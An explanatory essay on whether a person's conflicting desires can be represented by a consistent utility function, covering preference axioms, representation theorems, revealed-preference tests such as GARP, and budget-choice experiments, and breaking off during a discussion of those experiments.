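# Can a person's conflicting desires be captured by a consistent utility function?

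## What it would mean to capture someone's desires in a formal system

Preference theory is the branch of economics and philosophy that describes what people want by ranking the things they might get. Its main tool is the utility function, which gives each of those things a number, with higher numbers for the things a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers, and philosophers use them to work out what a rational person would do. Real people are hard to describe this way. Suppose a woman named Ruth wants to be thin and also wants to eat cake. She thinks stealing is wrong, but she would steal bread for a starving child without much hesitation. A list of what she wants would seem to contradict itself.

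One view is that people who feel conflicted have desires that are complicated but consistent. They want many things, some more than others, and what they experience as conflict is the effort of weighing them. On this view, a very long but perfectly consistent utility function describes their desires. Some who hold this view offer a person who behaves consistently as proof that such a function exists. The rival view is that some people's desires really do conflict, and that no utility function, however long, matches them. The two sides often talk past each other because "preference", "consistent" and "capture" each have several meanings, and it is easy to switch between them mid-argument.

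### Options, preferences and numbers

In the theory, options are alternatives of which a person gets exactly one. Being thin and eating cake are not options in this sense, since Ruth could have both, or neither. Everyday talk about preference often compares things that aren't options in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. This might mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If they already own a cat, it might mean that they prefer having both to having only the cat.

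So we have to start with the combinations. Ruth could be thin and eat cake, be thin without cake, be heavier with cake, or be heavier without it. Suppose she ranks them in that order. The ranking is consistent, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 match it. It also reflects both of her desires, because she prefers having cake at either weight and prefers being thin with or without cake. Her problem is that she can't have the top option. The bread example works the same way, provided her objection to theft is one consideration among others. She would most like the child fed and nothing stolen, then the child fed by theft, then no theft and a hungry child, and last a theft that leaves the child hungry.

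A preference relation is the full list of which option a person ranks above, below or level with which other. A utility function, stated properly, is an assignment of numbers to options such that the preferred option always gets the higher number, and options the person ranks level get the same one. In symbols, with u(A) for the number that goes to option A:

u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B.

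Only the order of the numbers matters here. For Ruth's four options 900, 12, 3 and −7 would do as well as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and nothing in either list tells anyone how badly she wants the cake. (Getting strengths of desire out of the numbers takes extra assumptions about how she ranks gambles, the axioms of expected utility.)

Ruth's utility function therefore describes her preferences, not a substance called utility that she is chasing. Economists once took utility to be pleasure, and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked this view, Pareto because nobody could accurately measure pleasure. Economists then made preference the basic notion and used the numbers to summarise it.

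### Wanting, saying and choosing

A desire is for one thing, as when Ruth wants cake, whereas a preference compares two things. A utility function has to match a person's total preferences, which rank two options by everything the person cares about. Ruth's liking for cake gives her only a partial ranking, based on taste, and her wish to be thin gives her another. These partial rankings conflict over whether to have dessert, but that doesn't show whether her total ranking is inconsistent.

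José Luis Bermúdez has argued that certain nearly circular preferences can be rational. *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations* (2022) replies that he has mistaken reasons, desires and emotions for genuine preferences, which a person forms only by weighing reasons in a coherent way. The paper is right that conflicting desires don't prove conflicting preferences. But it doesn't show that Ruth always finishes weighing her reasons, or that she would reach the same result twice. So even if we define preferences as the product of successful weighing, we still have to find out whether Ruth has any.

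Ruth's preferences are distinct from what she says and what she chooses. Her statement that "nobody should ever steal" may be a hasty summary that she would amend as soon as someone mentioned the child. Her choices depend on what she believes as well as on what she wants. If she takes the lemon cake because she thinks the chocolate has run out, her choice is poor evidence that she prefers lemon. Some preferences never lead to a choice. People who buy a lottery ticket would prefer it to win, but they can't choose whether it does.

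In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed avoiding these complications by defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to the mind. Most economists have not gone as far, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing dispute between those who treat preferences as states of mind and those who treat them as patterns in behaviour. If preferences are only patterns of choice, Ruth's sincere wish to skip dessert does not count as a preference on the evenings when she eats it.

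### What people mean by "inconsistent"

In the strictest sense, an inconsistency is a logical contradiction. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin gives the simplest example, a desire that some state of affairs both obtain and not obtain, and sets it aside along with other desires that are logically impossible to satisfy. Such cases are hard to find in ordinary life. For a moral example, Bernard Williams (1965) had to invent a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports as such and ought to go foxhunting as such, and Williams doubted that there was anything interesting to say about him. Ruth's conflict is different. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell 1988) uses a test from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, under which a set of rules is consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. "Don't steal" and "feed hungry children" pass, because people could obey both in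 a world with enough bread. Ruth contradicts herself only if she asserts that every theft is wrong and also that this one is not, and she would probably resolve that by withdrawing the general claim.

Even a conflict that looks like a flat contradiction can often be restated without one. Williams's example was Agamemnon, who ought to sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail, and ought not to. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's restatement, in which Agamemnon ought to further the expedition, ought to refrain from killing, and as things stand can't do both. Deriving a contradiction from this takes two more principles: that whoever ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both together, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. It then follows both that Agamemnon ought to do the pair and that it is not the case that he ought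 to. Williams gave up the first principle. Beirlaen thinks that goes too far, because people regularly combine their obligations and reason well when they do, so he would keep the principle for cases where doing both is possible. Either solution also works for Ruth, who wants the taste of cake and wants to be thin. It does not follow that she wants an impossible combination of the two, let alone that she has contradicted herself.

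Economists usually use "inconsistency" differently, to mean the violation of an axiom, a general rule about how choices should fit together. Suppose Ruth picks tea when offered tea or coffee, but coffee when offered tea, coffee or cocoa. She has broken the common rule that whatever a person picks from a menu, they also pick from any shorter version of it that still contains that item. But she has not asserted anything. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, reports the economist Amartya Sen's point that two acts of choice, taken on their own, may not contradict each other as a statement and its negation do. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's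 aims or values.

We can't tell from people's behaviour alone whether their desires are inconsistent. We also need an assumption about what they wanted. The online essay *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives an example. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley to San Francisco and San Jose to Berkeley will waste a great deal of money on taxis. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose may pay for the same rides, and there is nothing wrong with that.

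Theorists disagree about which rules a person's choices must obey to count as consistent. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) uses two rules. The first is that an option picked from a menu is also picked from any shorter menu that contains it. The second is that an option picked from each of two menus is also picked when the menus are combined. In the paper's setting, a person can obey both rules without having transitive preferences. Preferences are transitive when anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Whether people are "consistent" may therefore depend on which author's rules are used.

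Conflict can also mean the feeling of being torn. This sense is the closest to ordinary speech and the worst guide to the others. Ruth may agonise over the dessert trolley every Friday but always walk away from it, and then her choices break no rule. People can also have inconsistent preferences without feeling torn. In an example of Schumm's from 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a woman is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is prettier and she finds their green and blue balls equally attractive. She prefers the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. Her preferences run in a circle, though she finds every comparison easy and feels no conflict. This can happen if some differences are too small for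 her to notice. The red ball in the third box might lie between the other two in quality, too close to either for her to see a difference.

### A consistent description and a consistent person

Call the boxes A, B and C. Three sentences describe the woman's preferences: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most theorists build it into the meaning of "prefer" that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. The three sentences are consistent with that rule, since each concerns a different pair. They contradict one another once we add transitivity, because the first two then imply that she prefers A to C, which the third rules out. A theorist can accept the ban on preferring both ways without requiring transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the logicians who founded the formal study of preference, Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik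 von Wright in 1963, stated the two as separate principles.

Such a theory can be entirely precise. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) describes a choice rule that picks x from x and y, y from y and z, z from x and z, and x when all three are available. The rule makes exactly one choice from every set of options, even though its pairwise choices form a cycle.

No utility function over A, B and C can match the woman's preferences. It would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. A utility function also can't represent preferences that have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person may be unable to say whether they prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If they neither rank one above the other nor hold them equally bad, any two numbers will misdescribe their preferences,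 because one number must be greater than the other or equal to it.

A consistent formal system can describe a person whose preferences are circular or incomplete, just as a court reporter can accurately record the testimony of a witness who contradicts himself. The case for a hidden utility function most often goes wrong by overlooking this. It is close to a truism that some consistent description of Ruth exists, and this doesn't support the claim that she has a utility function, which would require her preferences to be of a particular kind.

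On the philosopher Donald Davidson's view, the three sentences about the boxes do contradict each other, because transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. He compared "preferred to" with "longer than". If length were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring it with a number meant, and he thought we must likewise interpret preference as transitive. If he is right, the woman has no preferences among the boxes, and a theorist needs another verb for what she does. But she goes on picking boxes as she did before, and her choices still don't fit a utility function.

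### Recording, predicting and stating

Whether a utility function captures someone's desires also depends on what the function is for. The least demanding use is to record past choices. Anyone who has watched Ruth for a month can date each of her options and assign 1 to those she chose and 0 to those she passed up, so that Tuesday's cake gets a 1 and the cake she refused on Wednesday gets a 0. This method always works, even for the woman with the ornaments, because her options are now "A on Monday" and so on, rather than A, B and C. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* concludes that if performing an action is enough to show that it maximised the agent's utility, we can interpret the agent as maximising utility whether or not she behaves consistently. Such a record is therefore no evidence of consistency.

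Predicting new choices is harder. A function can fit the month's record perfectly and still fail to predict a choice about next Friday's party, which isn't in the record. To predict that choice, the function must relate Friday to evenings that have already happened. The online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but questions whether it is the most useful of the endlessly many models available. It recommends looking at psychological models that follow a person's attention as it shifts during a decision.

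The most ambitious use of a utility function is to describe what a person wants. Suppose a function correctly predicts that Ruth will eat cake at every party for the rest of the year, because it assigns a higher number to eating cake than to declining it. Suppose Ruth also regrets each slice and, when she thinks it over calmly, would rather not eat it. A function that described what she wants might well assign the higher number to declining, and it would then predict her behavior less accurately.

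A list of her dinners does not contain the evidence needed to choose between the two functions. *Consistencies as meta preferences* argues that one must know both a person's preferences and their preferences about those preferences. The author's favourite film depends on mood. The author would not want to be rid of these changes of mood, but would like more control over them and would give up a few of the blackest moods. A utility function that stated what this person wants would have to account for the moods the author wants to keep and give less weight to the others, and a record of films watched would not show which were which.

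## What the axioms guarantee

Nobody has written out Ruth's utility function, so anyone who believes she has one needs an indirect argument. The usual argument is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences satisfy given axioms if and only if a utility function of a given kind matches them. The simplest of these theorems takes a few lines to prove.

### A finite list of options

Write A ≽ B for "the person ranks A at least as high as B". If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the person prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the person ranks them level, written A ~ B. The theorem needs two axioms:

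- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If the number of options is finite and the person's ranking obeys both axioms, a utility function always exists. One such function defines u(A) as the number of options the person ranks no higher than A, counting A itself.

To see that the recipe works, suppose the person prefers A to B. By transitivity, every option that ranks no higher than B also ranks no higher than A, so A's count includes everything in B's. It also includes A itself, which B's count does not because A ranks above B, so u(A) > u(B). If the person is indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity the same options count toward both, so u(A) = u(B). Completeness ensures that every pair of options falls under one of these two cases, so a higher number always means a preferred option.

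For Ruth's four combinations of weight and cake, the recipe gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. If she ranked the middle two equally, it would give 4, 3, 3 and 1.

The theorem also holds in reverse. Any preferences that a utility function matches must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. When the axioms fail, the recipe still produces numbers, but they misrepresent the preferences. The preferences of the woman with the ornaments run in a circle, so each box ranks no lower than itself and one other. Each box therefore gets a 2, which would mean that she doesn't care which one she takes.

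Desires do not appear in the proof, so Ruth could have a hundred conflicting desires and still have a utility function, provided she ends up with a complete and transitive ranking. This supports the view that conflicted people may be consistent underneath. But the theorem assumes this ranking, so it gives no reason to think Ruth has one.

Completeness is the harder axiom to take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether a person should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, since someone who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may choose without having made that judgement.

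### Infinitely many options

Counting doesn't work with infinitely many options, because many of the counts would be infinite. If the options can be put in a list, even an endless one, we can add up weights instead. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and u(A) is the total weight of the options that rank no higher than A. The weights add up to 1, so every total is finite, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

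Quantities like body weight, money and time have more possible values than any list can hold. When options vary in such quantities, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. Suppose Ruth always chose the prospect in which she weighs less, however small the difference, and considered cake only when the weights were exactly equal. Theorists call this a lexicographic ranking because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

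Her ranking has no gaps and no circles, but no utility function matches it. Suppose some function u did. At each weight she prefers cake to no cake, so u gives "this weight, cake" a higher number than "this weight, no cake", and the range between the two numbers contains a fraction. The ranges for different weights can't overlap, because she prefers everything at a lower weight to everything at a higher one. Each weight therefore needs its own fraction. But all the fractions can be put in a list, and all the weights between 50 and 60 kilos can't, so there are too few fractions for u to exist.

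In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a further condition, continuity, rules out such cases. Suppose a series of options gets ever closer to A, and a person ranks every option in the series at least as high as B. Continuity requires them to rank A at least as high as B too, and the same holds for "at most as high". For ordinary bundles of goods, complete, transitive and continuous preferences always have a utility function. Ruth's lexicographic preferences violate continuity. She prefers 59.9, 59.99 or 59.999 kilos without cake to 60 kilos with it, but she prefers 60 kilos with cake to exactly 60 kilos without it.

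This may not matter much for real people. Bathroom scales show a finite number of weights, and any consistent ranking of a finite list has a utility function, including the lexicographic one. Still, the example shows that it is logically possible to have a fully consistent ranking without a utility function.

### Adding gambles

So far only the order of the numbers has mattered, but order isn't enough for weighing risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with two coin tosses. The first yields an option with a utility of 2 or 4, and the second yields one with a utility of 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

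The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got around this in 1944 by having the person rank gambles as well as sure things. Write pA + (1−p)B for a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. The prizes can themselves be gambles, and the theory treats a gamble on gambles as the same thing as a simple gamble with the same overall chances. There are four axioms, which apply to all gambles A, B and C. The first two are completeness and transitivity, as before. The other two are:

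- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- Independence: for any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Continuity means that, of three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Many people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the risk. Independence means that if two gambles have the same chance of the same prize, a person can ignore that prize when comparing them. Many people violate this seemingly harmless axiom in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

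Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the person always ranks gambles by expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble L with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

and L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The construction is easiest to follow with three outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses holidays. Suppose Ruth likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Then offer her Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she ranks the two level. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then

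u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

Now take two gambles she has never thought about. G gives her an 80 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam. H gives her a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff, 20 per cent of Bangkok and 30 per cent of Amsterdam.

EU(G) = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60

EU(H) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65

So she should prefer H. The axioms explain why multiplying and adding gives the right answer. Ruth ranks Bangkok level with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and by independence she can swap one for the other inside any gamble. After the swap, G is a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and H is a 65 per cent chance, with Amsterdam otherwise. Cardiff is her favourite, so she prefers H, which gives her the better chance of it.

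This function predicts Ruth's choices, unlike a dated list of the ones she has already made. If she obeys the axioms throughout, her one answer about Bangkok determines how she ranks every possible gamble on the three cities.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the expected utilities of G and H become 3.4 and 3.6, in the same order as before. In general, if u fits a person's preferences over gambles, so does any function au + b where a is positive, and no others do. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to a positive linear transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Squaring the numbers would keep the cities in order, but Bangkok would drop to 0.5625, which would imply that Ruth would accept a 56.25 per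 cent chance of Cardiff in its place, and she won't.

So the scale does carry some information about distances. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in both versions. But the scale doesn't show that Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam, because that ratio holds in only one version. The scale also can't be used to compare two people. Ruth and a friend could give identical answers about every gamble even if Ruth loved Cardiff and her friend considered it only the least bad option.

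### When nobody supplies the odds

Ruth rarely knows the odds, so she relies on her own beliefs about them. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover both a person's beliefs and their utilities from their preferences.

Savage began with states of the world, which the person can't control, and outcomes, which the person cares about. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, retells Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. If the egg is good, breaking it makes a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, the cook has to throw the whole omelette away.

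The cook's preferences first determine probabilities. Suppose the cook would rather bet on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize. Then the cook must think a good egg is more likely than heads. Comparing the egg with combinations of coin tosses eventually narrows its probability to a single number. Utilities can then be derived much as they were for the holidays. Suppose the cook puts the chance of a good egg at 0.9, and values a six-egg omelette at 1, a five-egg omelette at 0.8 and no omelette at 0. Breaking the egg then has an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it out has an expected utility of 0.8, so the cook breaks it.

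Savage's theorem assumes that a person's preferences over acts satisfy six axioms. The first is that the preferences are complete and transitive. The second, the sure-thing principle, is a version of independence that lets people ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome. The next two keep beliefs and desires separate by requiring that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on the state it occurs in, and that which event someone would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. The last two require that the person isn't indifferent between everything, and that any state of affairs can be divided into sufficiently unlikely ones. For anyone who satisfies all six, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and a utility function unique up to a positive linear transformation, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

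Savage's theorem requires a person to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather" if its value is not to depend on the state. One of the assignments then pairs "lemonade in hot weather" with the state in which it is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more carefully a theorist describes the outcomes, the more of these nonsensical assignments a person has to rank. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that avoids them, in which people rank only propositions they think could be true. In his theory, however, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two things is more likely.

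### What the theorems leave open

All these results show that anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function. Whether any living person satisfies them is an empirical question. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott calls the people the standard theorems fit "hyperrational angels", who have perfectly coherent beliefs and never make a wrong decision. Ordinary people overlook logical consequences and have no opinion about many possibilities. It is hard to believe that Ruth could tell a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff from a 74 per cent chance, yet the axioms require her to rank infinitely many gambles consistently. No record of choices could confirm that she does, though economists can use a theorem by Sydney Afriat to check whether a finite record of purchases fits some utility function.

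Elliott's own theorem requires less, because its axioms apply only to some of a person's preferences. Someone who maximises expected utility over a limited class of gambles, but not elsewhere, can therefore still have utilities. Elliott acknowledges that such a theorem is less useful for explaining or predicting the person's preferences as a whole.

A utility function may also be far too long to write down. If Ruth's options differ in thirty yes-or-no respects, there are over a billion of them. The counting recipe assigns a number to each, but to find even one of those numbers, she would already have to know how that option compares with all the others. A short formula, such as one that adds a fixed amount for each good thing, requires further assumptions. A theorem Debreu published in 1960, for example, assumes that how a person ranks some goods never depends on how much they have of the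 others. Ruth would violate this assumption if she wanted coffee only when there was cake.

A proof that a utility function exists may not provide a method for finding it. If the list of options is infinite, there may be no way to compute the function at all. Such a list has more possible rankings than there are computer programs, so for most of those rankings, no program calculates a matching utility function. Ruth's brain is finite, and this argument doesn't show that her ranking is one of these.

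Some mathematicians accept a proof that something exists only if it comes with a method for constructing it. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, shows that the standard expected utility theorem fails under their rules. The problem begins with the assumption that a person who prefers neither of two gambles must be indifferent between them. Suppose one gamble is better when some quantity is above 1 and the other is better when it is below 1, and the person can measure the quantity only to within a small margin. If the true value is 1, no measurement will show which gamble is better or establish that they are equally good. Prasad distinguishes this inability to compare from indifference, and gives an example in which preferences satisfy suitably adapted axioms but have no expected utility function of the required kind. To restore the theorem, Prasad adds the assumption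 that one can either identify two gambles, one better than the other, or establish that the person is indifferent between all the gambles.

### Bookkeeping or something in the mind

Even if Ruth satisfies the axioms and someone has worked out her numbers, it is unclear whether 0.75 measures anything in her head. Buchak separates two questions. The first is whether preferences define utility or only provide evidence of it. The second is whether utility is psychologically real, perhaps as strength of desire, or just a convenient way to represent preferences. Functionalists think utility is real but partly defined by its role in preferences.

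In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend about the strongest possible version of the bookkeeping view. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they observe that no physiological examination could find a person's coefficient of risk aversion, a number for how much the person dislikes gambles, because only choices reveal it. They argue that if a new theory based on evidence about the mind predicts different choices, economists can test it on choices, and if it doesn't, the change is empty. In another passage, quoted by the economics site Econlib (2006), they say that using brain science to refute an economic theory is as absurd as arguing that the brain's limbic system does not exist because drug addicts maximise a utility function.

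They have a better argument from the mathematics than either of these. Suppose the true strength of Ruth's desire for Bangkok, on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, is 0.5625, and that she evaluates gambles by averaging the square roots of her desires. Since the square root of 0.5625 is 0.75, she will rank every gamble on the three cities exactly as she would if her desire were 0.75 and she averaged it in the usual way. Elliott makes the general point that these theorems fix a unique utility function only relative to an assumed rule for combining desires with probabilities. So even someone who knew all of Ruth's preferences over gambles couldn't tell from them alone which number is the strength of her desire. Someone on the bookkeeping side can reasonably ask what real difference there is between the two descriptions of Ruth.

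*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) gives the best reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, arguing that they confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see only the trails that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. The paper's first premise is that the best theories of economic decisions refer to something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. The second is that in any normal science, people provisionally accept that whatever the best theories refer to is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The third is that economics is a normal science. The paper concludes that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

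Dietrich and List also think the difference shows up in practice. In an example they take from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest chooses the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when the large apple is gone. Either politeness or a desire for the host's approval could explain these choices, but the guest would describe the two motives differently if asked, and they might lead the guest to act differently in other situations. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience can't replace the theory of choice, but they don't think it follows that economists should ignore the mind. A similar objection on Econlib is that Gul and Pesendorfer conflate psychology with neuroscience, when psychology, like economics, deals with mental states.

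Dietrich and List have the stronger argument about preferences. If two accounts of Ruth agree on every choice she has made so far but differ on what she would say about those choices, we can tell them apart by asking her, and the only reason not to is a rule about what counts as economics. Their argument gives less support to the reality of utility. It supports the reality of whatever the best theory refers to, and they reject as dogma the idea that a theory of choice must have people maximising something. The best theory of Ruth may be that she takes the first dessert that seems good enough. The argument would then support the claim that she has a standard for what is good enough, but not that she has a utility function.

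The two camps also disagree about people who break the axioms. On the bookkeeping view, the woman with the ornaments has no utility function, because a utility function is only a summary of preferences and no function can summarise hers. Elliott, who takes utilities to be real degrees of desire, agrees about cases like hers, because utilities, unlike preferences, can't run in a circle. But other realists can say that a person has a utility function and sometimes fails to act on it. Buchak would similarly say that someone who usually gets up at seven to run, but occasionally oversleeps, prefers to exercise in the morning.

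On the realist view, utility is something in the mind that preferences only give evidence of. This allows a person with inconsistent preferences to have a utility function, but it also makes consistent choices weaker evidence of what is in the mind. As Buchak notes, a person can maximise the expectation of some utility function that is not their own.

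## How consistent people's choices are when tested

Because nobody can rank every option they might ever face, economists observe what a person buys as prices change and check whether any utility function fits those purchases. Experimenters have run this test on well over a thousand people and found most of them fairly close to consistent. Psychologists have instead designed questions to tempt people into breaking one particular axiom, and large majorities do.

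### A test for shoppers

Suppose Ruth has £10 to spend on fruit and cake each day. On Monday a bag of fruit costs £1 and a cake costs £2, and she buys 2 bags of fruit and 4 cakes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 bags of fruit and 2 cakes. She spends the full £10 each time, but on either day she could have bought the other day's basket for £8.

If Ruth always wants more food, no utility function matches these purchases. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket and £2 worth of extra food, so the function would have to rank each basket above the other.

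Economists say that one basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it on a day when the other cost no more. Write pᵢ·x for what a basket x would have cost at the prices of day i. If Ruth bought xᵢ on day i, then xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ when

pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ.

These comparisons can form chains. If she bought x₁ when she could afford x₂, and x₂ when she could afford x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃, even if x₁ and x₃ were never both within her budget on the same day. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids certain loops. If xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or through a chain, then xᵢ must not have cost less than xⱼ on the day she bought xⱼ. Ruth's two baskets violate GARP with the shortest possible loop.

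Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all an economist needs to check. A finite set of purchases satisfies it if and only if some utility function ranks every basket the person bought at least as high as everything they could have afforded instead. The theorem also supplies a way to find such a function. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets it out, the purchases pass if and only if there is a number uₜ for each day and a positive number λₜ for each day such that, for every pair of days s and t,

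uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on day t, and λₜ can be read as the utility of an extra pound that day. For Ruth's Monday (day 1) and Tuesday (day 2), the inequalities are

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁(8 − 10) = −2λ₁

u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂(8 − 10) = −2λ₂.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose she had bought 4 bags of fruit and 3 cakes on Monday, and 3 bags of fruit and 4 cakes on Tuesday. Each basket cost £10 on the day she bought it and would have cost £11 on the other day, when she couldn't have afforded it, so her choices satisfy GARP. One utility function that fits these choices assigns each basket its Monday cost or its Tuesday cost, whichever is lower. Monday's basket has a utility of 10, and everything else she could afford on Monday has a utility of 10 or less, because it cost at most £10 that day. The same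 reasoning applies to Tuesday.

This function probably does not describe what Ruth wants from her shopping. Many other functions fit the two baskets equally well, and Andrews points out that the theorem guarantees that some function exists but does not identify the person's own. The test also treats Monday's and Tuesday's cake as the same good and assumes that Ruth's tastes stay the same overnight. Without those assumptions, any set of purchases would pass.

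### Measuring the distance from consistency

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and one careless purchase in fifty can mean a fail. To measure how badly someone fails, Afriat proposed shrinking their budgets. For a chosen fraction e, a basket counts as something Ruth could have bought only if it cost no more than e times what she spent. The critical cost efficiency index is the largest e at which all the violations disappear.

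Each day, Ruth spent £10 and passed up a basket that cost £8. If e is 0.9, the limit is £9, so the £8 basket still counts as a cheaper alternative and the violation remains. If e is 0.8, the limit is £8. Neither basket is cheaper than that, so a utility function can rank the two equally, and her index is 0.8. In *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues interpret the index as setting an upper bound on how much of their wealth people waste through inconsistent choices. On that interpretation, Ruth wasted at most a fifth of hers.

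A single number can't fully describe how consistent a person's choices are. One large mistake can lower the index more than many small ones. A later version of *Revealed Rationality* notes that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if the violation depends on two baskets costing exactly the same.

What counts as a good score is also unclear. The economist Hal Varian suggested a threshold of 0.95, but that number doesn't follow from the theory. A better method is to compare people with simulated shoppers who choose at random, because some tests are very easy to pass. If Ruth's income rose so fast that each year's budget covered everything in the last one with money to spare, she could buy whatever she liked and never violate GARP. A demanding test needs many budgets that cross, so that each allows something the other doesn't. In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior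 under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) found that about 20 per cent of random choosers passed perfectly when they made only ten choices, but none of 25,000 did when they made fifty.

### The budget experiments

In the 2007 experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, divided tokens between two accounts in each of 50 rounds by picking a point on a sloping line on a computer screen. When the line was steep, each extra token in one account meant giving up several in the other. The computer then chose one account at random, with odds the participants knew, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one round at 50 cents a token. The participants were in effect choosing how much to buy of two goods, money if the first account was chosen and money if the second was.

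The 93 subjects chose far more consistently than random choosers. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), a later paper by some of the same economists, gives the subjects' average consistency index as 0.954, with 60 of them above 0.95. The 25,000 simulated random choosers averaged 0.60, and none scored above 0.95.

Some of the most interesting participants behaved as if they had two conflicting attitudes to risk. One put everything into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as someone indifferent to risk would, but split the tokens almost evenly when the prices were close, as someone who refused all risk would. Choi and colleagues observe that each habit is consistent with expected utility but that the two together are not. They fitted a more flexible function, which for equally likely accounts is

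U = α·u(smaller payoff) + u(larger payoff), with α at least 1.

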